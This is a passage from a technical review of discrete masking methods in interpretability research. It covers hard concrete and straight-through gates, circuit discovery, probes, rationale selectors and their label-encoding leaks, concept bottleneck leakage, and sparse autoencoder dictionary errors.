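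As with other relaxations, the error is in the objective rather than in the gradient. The penalty is the same for a gate that is 1 per cent open as for one that is fully open, and the task loss is computed on networks with partly open gates. After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and set each gate to $1.2\,\sigma(a) - 0.1$, clipped to between 0 and 1. A gate with $a = -2.4$ is then fully shut, although at $\beta = 0.5$ it was at least partly open on 23 per cent of its training draws. Gates with $a$ between $-2.4$ and 2.4 stay partly open. Partly open gates are harmless in a compressed network, but a component has to be either in a circuit or out of it, so circuit researchers add a final threshold.

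### Edge Pruning

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses hard concrete gates on the connections between components. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. Edge Pruning keeps the outputs separate, so each later component has its own gate for every earlier output. A gate $z$ replaces the output $y$ with $z\,y + (1-z)\,\tilde{y}$, where $\tilde{y}$ is the same component's output on a corrupted prompt. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, and the model must work out that Kristi gave something to Juana. The corrupted prompt uses the same template with different names.

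One loss term measures how much the masked model's predictions differ from the full model's, and a second pushes the share of removed connections towards a target. High sparsity was hard to reach with connection gates alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added gates that each remove all of a component's outgoing connections. At the end of training, a threshold such as 0.5 sets each gate to on or off.

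On a version of the names task with 30 templates, the method found circuits in GPT-2 Small that were as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer connections. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, where circuits with roughly 1,550 of the model's 3.88 million connections (about 0.04 per cent) matched the full model on a logic task.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers compiled from known programs, so they could check the results against the true circuits. It recovered both circuits perfectly. This is the best direct evidence that a relaxed mask can find the true circuit, but a compiled program is much tidier than a trained language model, which may have several overlapping ways of doing the same thing.

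### Straight-through masks

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives each attention head a trained number $w$ and a soft score $\sigma(w/T)$. In the forward pass, the $k$ heads with the highest scores get a gate of 1 and all others get 0. The backward pass computes gradients as if each gate were its soft score, and the temperature $T$ falls from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. The surrogate's slope is steepest at $w = 0$, but the gates actually switch at the $k$-th highest score. This mismatch changes how fast the values of $w$ move relative to one another, though the Adam optimizer cancels part of the effect. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also uses straight-through masks, to locate circuits tied to safety-related behaviour in language models.

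In the most thorough study of circuits found this way, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. The masks act on nodes, which are individual neurons, attention channels, or single reads from and writes to the running total. The edges of a circuit are the nonzero weights between its nodes.

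Each node has a mask parameter $\tau_i$ between $-1$ and 1. If $\tau_i$ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays frozen at its average over the training data, which researchers call mean ablation. With $H$ for the step function, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(H(\boldsymbol{\tau})\big) + c \sum_i H(\tau_i),$$

the task loss plus a price $c$ for every node kept. The backward pass replaces the step's derivative with that of a sigmoid, and Gao and colleagues call the result a "biased gradient approximation". Since the true gradient here is zero, any useful surrogate is biased, and what matters is whether it leads to good masks.

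The objective also differs from that of Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning, since it rewards good task performance rather than agreement with the full model. In principle, a mask could therefore score well by isolating a route to the right answer that the full model hardly uses.

### Results from the weight-sparse models

At any given task loss, circuits in the weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code about equally well. Learned masks also gave much smaller circuits at every target loss than attribution, which ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance and keeps the top ones.

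Some of the circuits are small enough to read. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. When the team froze the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, performance on the tasks fell sharply, so the full model depends on these nodes.

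A circuit for closing nested lists averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. This led to the prediction that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model stop treating the list as nested. The full, unpruned model failed in this way, as did dense models of similar ability. These failures are good evidence for the circuit because the test used no mask or surrogate gradient.

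### Problems with the trained masks

After training a mask, Gao and colleagues search for the number of nodes that just reaches the target loss, usually 0.15. This number sometimes differs substantially from the number the mask had at the end of training, so the circuit they report may never have been evaluated during training.

The pruned models are also often badly calibrated, so the team fits a scale and a shift to the models' outputs, and admits that it is unclear whether this is principled. The correction can change whether a circuit meets the loss target. Suppose a circuit's logit for the right answer is always 1 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Its loss is 0.31, which is too high. Doubling the logits lowers the loss to 0.13, so the same nodes now count as sufficient.

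Results also depend heavily on tuning. An automatic search adjusts eight settings, including the surrogate's temperature and the penalty per node. It takes 256 training runs for each pair of model and task, or 5,120 for one model on all 20 tasks. Early runs are generally poor, and later ones are much better. Even after this search, some nodes with almost no effect remain, and the researchers removed these by hand before interpreting a circuit.

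Gao and colleagues tried hard concrete gates for the same pruning and could not beat their straight-through method. When they used hard concrete to train the sparse models themselves, the loss was slightly higher at every sparsity. This doesn't show that the straight-through gradient is better, because the methods also differ in noise and penalty. Bhaskar and colleagues got good circuits from hard concrete gates, though they used different models and put the gates on connections.

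It is unclear how much of the trouble comes from the surrogate gradient. Borderline nodes could be oscillating the way rounded weights do, but poor local minima would also make results sensitive to tuning.

### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues state that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", a test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. The test's two requirements concern what one may change without affecting the model's behaviour.

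Suppose researchers claim that a neuron is above some level exactly when a variable holds a string. If they are right, replacing the neuron's value above that level with any other value it takes there should not change performance. Gao and colleagues tried a crude version of this test by allowing each node only two values. This preserved performance on some tasks but not others.

The other requirement is that, if nodes outside the circuit are irrelevant, replacing their activations with any values they take on ordinary text should not matter. Mean ablation is a weaker test because it tries only their average. For example, a circuit might favour the right answer by 0.5 logits, while two outside nodes each add either $+1$ or $-1$ and always cancel in the intact model. Each node averages zero, so the circuit is always right under mean ablation. If independent random draws replace the two values,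 they add $-2$ in a quarter of cases, which makes the answer wrong. In early experiments, the team found this requirement alone much harder to meet than mean ablation.

They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt a circuit more often than they help it, so the test is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. They also prefer it to replacing activations with those from a paired prompt, as Edge Pruning does, because activations outside the circuit would then still carry whatever information the two prompts share. In one of the Python tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a paired test would overlook the part of the model that copies the name.

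A mask that minimized the stated objective perfectly could still fail causal scrubbing, because the objective uses mean ablation. The failure is therefore mostly not due to the gradient. Training against random replacements would address the requirement on nodes outside the circuit more directly than a better surrogate gradient would.

### Three gaps between training and the finished mask

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) distinguishes the ways a soft choice can lead to a bad hard one. Its definitions are written for logic-gate networks but apply equally to masks.

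The training gap is the loss soft training reaches minus the lowest loss any soft mask could reach. The relaxation gap is the lowest soft loss minus the lowest hard loss, which is zero or negative because hard masks are a special case of soft ones. The discretization gap, as before, is the change in loss from rounding the trained mask.

For a single gate with loss $(z - 0.4)^2$, the best soft setting is $z = 0.4$, where the loss is 0. The best hard setting is $z = 0$ (shut), where the loss is 0.16. If training stops too early, at $z = 0.6$, the loss is 0.04, but rounding opens the gate and raises the loss to 0.36.

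| Gap | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.04 − 0 | 0.04 |
| Relaxation | 0 − 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Discretization | 0.36 − 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Sum | 0.36 − 0.16 | 0.20 |

Gerlach calls the sum the discrete optimality gap, which is how much worse the finished mask is than the best hard mask. A user would want to know this gap, but only the discretization gap is easy to measure, because measuring the others requires knowing the best possible mask.

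A straight-through mask uses hard gates throughout, so its relaxation and discretization gaps are both zero as long as the mask stays the same after training. If such a mask leaves this gate open, the loss is 0.36 both during and after training, which is 0.20 higher than the best mask's loss. The whole error is now in the training gap, where it is harder to detect.

### Evidence on the discretization gap

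Some circuit methods can still have a large discretization gap. *S^3martCirc* (2026) gives each component soft coefficients for being unimportant, for passing information on and for processing it. It makes hard assignments only at evaluation, when it keeps a component if the last two coefficients sum to more than the first. A component whose last two coefficients sum to 0.51, against 0.49 for the first, therefore goes from roughly half present to fully present.

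Research on shrinking language models has also moved away from relying on hard concrete gates alone. In *DPMA*, Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026) remove whole sub-networks, called experts, from models that have many of them. They begin with hard concrete gates, but point out that controlling the expected number of experts does not settle which ones to keep. If each of a hundred gates is nonzero half the time, the expected count is 50, but no particular set of 50 experts has been selected. In a later stage, they therefore keep exactly the required number in the forward pass and continue training with a straight-through estimator.

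In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the randomness instead, because the gates sampled during training do not match the fixed gates used afterward. Their penalty starts smooth and gradually sharpens into a count. They prove that, under certain conditions, training approaches a point where the relaxed objective has no downhill direction within the budget, and that the final mask has exactly the required size. They do not prove that the mask is the best of that size. Their gates can also exceed 1, which amplifies a component. A compressed model can absorb the extra factor into its weights, but a circuit with amplified components is no longer part of the original model.

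Yousefi and colleagues found that the gap in logic-gate networks grew with depth under ordinary soft training. This is also a concern for masks, since they act on many layers at once. Gumbel noise alone narrowed the gap, and adding the hard forward pass narrowed it further but slowed training.

### Confident gates that round badly

Gerlach proves that rounding can add substantial error even when every gate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose 100 interchangeable gates each add 0.64 to the output when fully open, and the output should be 0.64. If every gate is 1 per cent open, the soft output is exactly right. Rounding shuts them all, so the output drops to 0 and the squared error rises by $0.64^2 = 0.4096$. Opening just one gate would have given the correct output. With 10,000 gates, each 0.01 per cent open, rounding would add the same error.

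The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but training may not find them. A mask with one fully open gate is an equally good soft solution, and it can be rounded without loss. Still, nearly shut gates are weak evidence that a mask is safe to round, especially if many components have similar functions.

Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs also support this. How evenly a neuron's weight was spread across its 16 operations correlated only weakly with the damage from fixing it to one operation (0.02 to 0.45, depending on the layer and network). The slope of the loss multiplied by the change in the neuron's output predicted the damage better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.99. But this worked only for the operation that already had the most weight, which typically changed the output very little. When Gerlach used the same estimate to choose among all the operations, it tended to select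 ones that changed the output a lot, and a slope predicts the effect of large changes poorly. Attribution has a similar weakness because it uses slopes to predict the effect of removing a component entirely, which may partly explain why learned masks beat it in OpenAI's tests.

Fixing the choices before the end of training usually helped. In one network, rounding the choices only at the end gave 64.6 per cent accuracy. Fixing them all at once and then continuing to train the rest of the network gave 66.4 per cent, and fixing them one by one according to predicted damage gave 66.3 per cent. The network seems to benefit from adapting to the fixed choices, whatever the schedule for fixing them.

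### Soft and straight-through masks on a shared benchmark

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026) attribute much of the tuning and instability in mask learning to the sparsity penalty and approximate gradients, and their method uses neither. At each training step, it draws a random budget $k$ and gives every component a soft gate $\sigma(s + c_k)$, where $s$ is the component's trained score and the shift $c_k$ makes the gates add up to $k$. Training over all budgets at once produces a single ranking of components, from which users can take a circuit of any size. The evaluation uses hard masks, so its results include any damage from rounding the gates.

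It leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of circuit methods, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer a circuit retains, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A circuit that matched the model exactly would score about 1, so 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a measure based on accuracy, on which their method also does well.

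In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use a straight-through method with Gumbel noise and a hard choice of $k$ components. On the benchmark's public test data, a single untuned run beat the circuits that Arora and colleagues had released, both on a measure that penalizes overshooting the model and on how much disabling the circuit hurts task performance. The comparison shows that a straight-through mask can work well without hundreds of tuning runs, but not which kind of gradient is better, because the two methods also have different training objectives.

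Vaidyanathan and colleagues rank components by adding up the surrogate gradients recorded during training, after some rescaling and clipping. They do not use the components' final scores because Adam distorts the scores' relative sizes. A systematic error in the surrogate gradients therefore has an unusually direct effect on the ranking.

### Sufficient circuits and smallest circuits

Researchers can directly test whether a circuit suffices by disabling everything outside it, whichever gradient produced its mask. The result depends on the examples they use and on how they disable components.

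Proving that a circuit is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller one. A model with 1,000 components has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible circuits of ten components, and a training run covers very few of them. A "minimal" circuit from a learned mask is therefore the smallest one that the search found. A biased gradient, poor tuning or an unlucky start can each make that circuit larger than necessary.

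This affects OpenAI's 16-fold figure, which compares the search's results on sparse and dense models. If the search found the smallest circuits in the sparse model but circuits twice the necessary size in the dense one, the true ratio would be 8. Gao and colleagues tuned the search separately for each model, which makes a large imbalance less likely. The figure is still a useful measure of how easily their method finds small circuits.

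A weaker kind of minimality is easier to check. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit locally minimal if removing any single component breaks its faithfulness. It proves that one of its algorithms always ends at such a circuit. Applying the same check to a learned mask takes one test per component and no gradient. It would have identified unnecessary nodes like those that Gao and colleagues removed by hand. But a locally minimal circuit can still be larger than necessary. If one component adds 2 to a score and another subtracts 2, removing either one alone changes the model's behaviour, even though both could be removed together without any effect.

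Backup components further complicate the search for a smallest circuit. In GPT-2, primary attention heads copy the right name to the output in the names task, and backup heads take over if researchers disable the primaries. Either group might be enough to produce the behaviour, but stopping it may require disabling both, so the smallest sufficient circuit need not be the smallest set that the behaviour depends on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much disabling each group reduced the model's preference for the right name. The backups scored 0.74 and the primaries only 0.14, because the backups had compensated when the primaries were disabled. When the researchers held some later heads at their normal values to limit this compensation, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A mask trained on the uncorrected measure could favour the backups even with a perfect gradient.

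The learned circuit also depends on the choice of examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods return one circuit per task, which implicitly assumes that the model has a single mechanism for it. If the model handles half of the examples one way and half another, the smallest circuit that suffices for the whole dataset contains both mechanisms, and the mask doesn't show which parts belong to which.

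## Probes that make hard choices

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information, whereas a circuit mask preserves something the model already does. An ordinary linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. Its loss is smooth, so backpropagation gives the correct gradient without a surrogate. A discrete probe must also choose what to read. Depending on the design, it selects neurons, input words, the size of a subspace (the space spanned by a few directions in the activation vector) or a part of the network.

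Some discrete choices need no surrogate gradient. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) selects neurons with an L1 penalty on a linear probe that reads all of a model's layers at once. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust its strength until the number of remaining neurons is within 5 per cent of a target. They then train a new probe on those neurons without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage of the remaining weights. The L1 penalty is continuous, though not differentiable at zero, and for this kind of probe the training problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima. However, the selected neurons are not always the most informative set of that size.

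### Subnetwork probing

A common alternative to a linear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that takes a model's activations as input. It can find more complicated patterns, but with enough parameters it may learn the task by itself. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, tried to avoid this by removing parts of the model instead of adding new ones. They froze the weights of BERT, a language model, and gave each neuron a hard concrete gate, about 55,000 gates in all. They trained the gates together with a simple output layer that predicts the property of interest.

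To see how much each probe learns by itself, they repeated the experiment on BERT with random weights. In one version they reset only the encoder, which left the learned word vectors intact, and in the other they reset everything. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the random ones. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
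|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Sentence structure | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Sentence structure | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Names | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the subnetwork probe is better at finding properties and worse at learning them by itself. It is better at finding them in all three tasks. The claim that it is worse at learning them rests mainly on the results for names with everything reset, and is wrong for part of speech, where the subnetwork probe scores higher on both random models. Still, the subnetwork probe has the larger gap between trained and random models in every case.

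The random-model scores also show that choosing gates is a way of learning. A mask and an output layer got 72 per cent of the part-of-speech tags right on a network with everything reset. A high score therefore means that the weights contain a subnetwork that can do the task, but the intact model may never use it.

The team also measured complexity by counting the bits needed to write down each probe. The mask has one gate for each of 72 weight matrices, so it takes 72 bits, and it still did well on part of speech and sentence structure. The MLP's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. But the 72 bits don't include the output layer, which for part of speech is itself a linear probe.

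The subnetworks for part of speech were in the lowest layers of trained BERT, followed by those for sentence structure and then names. In the model with a reset encoder, the subnetworks were spread evenly across layers. Earlier researchers had found the same order with ordinary classifiers at each layer, so the relaxation is unlikely to have produced it. There is no such second source of evidence for individual gates. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same method and rounds the gates with a threshold at inference, which can create a discretization gap like those in circuit masks.

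### Selecting words

Subnetwork probing uses one mask for every input. Other designs select parts of each input separately, usually words. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) wanted a classifier that could identify the evidence for its predictions. A selector network takes a whole beer review and samples which words to keep. A predictor network receives only those words and predicts the beer's rating for appearance, smell or palate. The two networks train together, with penalties that favour short, unbroken phrases. The selector uses an unbiased score-function gradient.

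Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the score function with a relaxation that closely resembles the hard concrete gate. Both teams measured precision, the percentage of selected words that fall in sentences people had marked as relevant. All the selectors kept 13 or 14 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent for smell and palate.

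| Selector | Gradient for the selection | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Score function | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Bastings and colleagues' copy of it | Score function | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| Bastings and colleagues | Relaxation | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

The relaxation did best, but this comparison does not isolate the gradient's effect. Lei and colleagues used a fixed penalty on the sampled number of words, whereas Bastings and colleagues penalized the expected number and adjusted the penalty to reach a chosen length. In addition, precision measures agreement with human readers, but a classifier can rely on words that no reader would choose.

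*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) provides a cleaner comparison. Its method, DiffMask, explains an existing model instead of training a new one. It replaces as many words as possible with a learned neutral vector while keeping the model's output close to the original. For a small sentiment classifier and sentences of up to 25 words, the team could find the smallest sufficient set of words by exact search. This let them check how often gradient training reached an optimal solution.

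The biased method, a relaxation with hard concrete gates, found the optimum for 33 per cent of sentences, compared with 9 per cent for REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline. Both kept about a third of the words. This is direct evidence about the choice of estimator, but it covers only one small model and no straight-through method. Cao and colleagues compared their mask with an MLP, which gives no evidence about other ways of training the gates.

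Reaching the optimum can make an explanation worse. In a toy task, a model classified whether a sequence contained more 8s than 1s. Exact search optimized the simpler objective perfectly but kept only a single 8. That was enough to produce the same answer, although the model had counted all the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. The full version of DiffMask reduces it by using a small network, trained on many examples, to predict the gates from the model's hidden states. It can drop a word only if the hidden states already indicate that the word is unnecessary. In the toy task, its attributions to hidden states matched the correct ones almost perfectly, with a divergence of 0.00 nats, compared with 0.27 for exact search.

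### Boundless Distributed Alignment Search

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a discrete probe to test whether a language model follows a proposed algorithm. They gave Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "say yes only if it costs between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars", followed by an amount. One hypothesis is that Alpaca computes two true-or-false values: whether the amount is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound.

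To test this, the researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of an activation vector from the second run into the first. Suppose the amount in the first prompt is 9.50, so the answer is no, and the amount in the second is 3.50. If the copied part encodes whether the amount is below the upper bound, Alpaca should now answer yes for 9.50. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

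The method learns a rotation of the 4,096-dimensional activation vector and assigns a block of the rotated dimensions to each value. The rotation has an ordinary gradient, but the size of a block is a whole number. An earlier version of the method required a separate run for each size. Boundless Distributed Alignment Search replaces the edges $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$ of a block with soft ones, so that dimension $k$ has the weight

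$$m_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k - b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - k}{\beta}\right).$$

The temperature $\beta$ falls during training. At each edge, about $4.4\beta$ dimensions have weights between 0.1 and 0.9, which is about 220 dimensions when $\beta$ is 50 and at most one when $\beta$ is 0.1. For evaluation, the team rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

Alpaca got 85 per cent of the answers right. The two-value hypothesis reached an interchange accuracy of 86 per cent, and a simpler one with only the lower bound reached 90 per cent. Accuracy peaked at about 70 per cent for a rival hypothesis in which the model computes the midpoint of the price range, and at about 72 per cent for another in which it represents the range as a single value. Block sizes that did not shrink to zero settled at 5 to 10 per cent of the vector, and accuracy stayed stable as the blocks shrank.

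The relaxation is a small part of the risk here. With the rotation held fixed, each edge has at most a few thousand possible positions, and researchers could test neighbouring ones directly. The rotation, however, has 16.8 million parameters, so it can fit accidental structure. On a model with random weights, the method found alignments with accuracies of up to 69 per cent, close to the 66 per cent from always giving the most common answer. These alignments fell to 0 per cent when the team changed the prompts, whereas Alpaca's stayed accurate. With a new price range, for example, its lower-bound alignment still scored 95 per cent.

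Training can also fail to find an alignment that exists. Wu and colleagues report the best of three runs because gradient descent may stop at a local optimum, and they do not treat failure to find an algorithm as proof that it is absent.

### Answers passed through the selection

When a selector and predictor train together, they can learn a code in which the selected token signals the label. Suppose every review contains both a full stop and a comma. The selector processes the whole review, determines whether it is positive, and keeps a full stop if it is and a comma if it isn't. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive". Accuracy is perfect and the selection is as short as possible, but the punctuation has nothing to do with the rating.

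*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that such codes are optimal under common conditions. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with the number of selected features, then the best joint solution selects at most one feature per example. With more features, the pattern of open and shut gates can also encode the selector's uncertainty.

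To detect a code, the paper uses a separate predictor, EVAL-X, trained on randomly chosen subsets of features. The positions in a random subset carry no information about the label, so EVAL-X must use the feature values. The paper also builds two selectors, BASE-X and REAL-X, with the same gradient method, REBAR, and the same penalty. BASE-X trains its predictor jointly with the selector, while REAL-X trains its predictor on random subsets. The table shows results on handwritten digits.

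| Selector | Gradient for the selection | Joint training | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Relaxation | Yes | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Score function | Yes | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | REBAR | Yes | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | REBAR | No | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified digits with 96 per cent accuracy from a single pixel, which is only possible if the pixel's position encodes the digit. BASE-X and REAL-X both use hard gates and an unbiased gradient, so comparing them shows that joint training is responsible for this encoding. Because the encoding is an optimum of the joint objective, a more accurate gradient could make it more likely.

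EVAL-X is trained on inputs that show about half of the 784 pixels, so an input that shows only one is far from its training data. Its evaluation also gives REAL-X an advantage, because REAL-X's own predictor is trained in the same way. But REAL-X also did best in a test that did not involve EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked each method's selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

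Joint training can also hide features that determine which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts death. A selector can read the blood test, select the more predictive image and omit the test, because the choice of image already reveals the test result. On synthetic data with such a feature, REAL-X always selected it, while the jointly trained methods did so in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. Jethani and colleagues attribute some of those successes to incomplete optimization.

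Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that a selector can create false correlations even in clean data. They trained a selector to keep about 10 per cent of each beer review, without regard to the rating. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy, whereas one trained on full reviews scored about 58 per cent on the same fragments. But the first predictor did poorly on validation data, so much of its accuracy may have been ordinary memorization. To counter the false correlations, they train a second selector to find fragments that mislead the predictor, then train the predictor to treat those fragments as uninformative.

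The high precision of the beer-review selectors suggests that joint training does not always produce a code. A frozen predictor cannot learn one, so DiffMask avoids the problem, as does the attention-head mask in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, which trains only the heads' scores. Designs such as Boundless Distributed Alignment Search also avoid it because they apply the same selection to every input, so the selection cannot carry information about any particular input. Frozen models have a different weakness, because masked inputs may be unlike anything in their training data.

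### Information in soft values

Relaxed choices can leak information in another way. The evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which predict human-labelled concepts and then use only those predictions to perform a task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognize two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on images that contained neither digit. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. The true concept labels would be 0 for every image, so they would allow only 50 per cent accuracy, but the second network reached 69 per cent using the probabilities.

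The probabilities carried extra information because they depend on how much an image resembles a four or a five. For "is a four", an image of a nine might get 0.02 and an image of a zero might get 0.0001. The second network can use this difference unless the values are rounded, which turns both into 0. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leak as the information the soft values give about the label once the hard values are known.

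The first network had finished training before the odd-even task began, so joint training did not cause this leak, but it can make such leaks worse. In another experiment, the label depended on three independent concepts, and the model had outputs for only two. Given the true on-off values of those two, the best possible AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) is 0.875. Joint training with soft values reached 0.999, so the two outputs also carried information about the missing concept.

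*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports more leakage in soft models than in hard ones. Its hard models also train the two stages independently, so this comparison does not separate the effect of hard values from that of separate training. The digit experiments do separate them. BASE-X leaked despite its hard values, while separate training stopped most of the leak in REAL-X. The 69 per cent result occurred despite separate training, but hard values would have prevented it.

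Hard values limit leakage but don't eliminate it. Ten on-off values have 1,024 combinations, more than enough to distinguish ten digits, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images. Word selectors can leak in two ways. Bastings and colleagues' gates may stay partly open at test time, so a predictor could learn something from the gate's value as well as from the choice of word. A straight-through selector prevents the first leak but not the second, because its forward pass is hard but still reveals which words were chosen.

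### Controls

The most common control uses random labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word type a random tag, so "love" always has the same tag. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Barez and colleagues note that when selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe found task-relevant structure.

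*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this task is unnaturally simple, since in real language "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task was substantially lower with a random model. The control score therefore depends on the model as well as the probe.

Recent studies design control labels to test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from models' written reasoning to predict success on a question. A probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position in the reasoning, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC exceeded the controls' by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, and all 50 probes in the main results beat their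 controls.

For a discrete probe, the control has to repeat the selection step. If researchers choose neurons with the real labels and then train a control on those neurons, the control has less freedom than the probe had. Likewise, if they report the best of three runs for the probe, they have to do the same for the control. But shuffled labels would not expose a selector's code, because no selector can predict them on new examples. The control would score at chance, and the real probe would look highly selective.

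One standard test trains a new predictor on the selected inputs and measures its accuracy on held-out examples, but this can miss the code too. Jethani and colleagues and *Don't be fooled* (2023) both point out that the new predictor can learn the same code from the positions of the missing features. Testing on held-out examples reveals memorization, but not a code that also works on new examples. To avoid this, the new predictor has to learn from subsets chosen independently of the label, as EVAL-X does.

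Random models give a baseline for what the probe can learn by itself, as in the BERT experiments. They cannot show that a trained model uses the information a probe finds, which requires an intervention such as the swaps in Alpaca. According to *Refit the Probe* (2026), removing a single direction and watching for damage is not enough. If the model stores the same information in a second direction, its behaviour may not change after the removal, and a probe trained afterwards could still find the information.

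## Whether bad dictionaries come from the gradient or the objective

Faults are harder to detect in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary than in a probe, because a probe can be checked against labels and nobody has labels for the features a language model uses. Researchers have still found that some latents change from one training run to the next, some merge several concepts, and some features never get a latent. A biased gradient could cause all of these faults by leading training away from the dictionary its designers wanted. Alternatively, training may optimize its objective well enough, but the objective may reward the wrong dictionary.

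### Telling the causes apart

One could test the gradient and the objective separately by changing only the estimator or only the loss and seeing whether the dictionary improves.

On synthetic data with known features, a check that takes less compute is to compare the loss of the correct dictionary with that of the trained one. If the trained dictionary has the lower loss, the correct dictionary doesn't minimize the objective, and a more accurate gradient would only lead to a wrong one more reliably. If the correct dictionary has the lower loss, training failed to minimize the objective. This doesn't prove the gradient was biased, because training with an exact gradient can also stop at a poor local minimum.

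### Wrong dictionaries with a lower loss

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran this check on their synthetic data, in which 11 of 50 features are active on average. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 5, which is too low. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. The trained latents had mixed in parts of correlated features.

A two-feature example shows why mixing features in one latent can reduce error. Suppose the SAE can use only one latent per input. Two perpendicular features of size 1 occur together in 20 per cent of inputs, and the first occurs alone in 30 per cent. With the correct dictionary, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, so the average squared error is 0.2. Tilting the first latent from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ makes the error 0.2 on inputs with both features and 0.2 on inputs with only the first, for an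 average of 0.1. Even a tiny tilt by an angle $\varphi$ helps, because it lowers the error on inputs with both features by about $2\varphi$ and raises the error on inputs with only the first by only about $\varphi^2$.

The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this more generally for an L0 that is too low. In one experiment, where two features were active on average, they started training at the correct dictionary with L0 set to 1.8, and training moved away from that dictionary.

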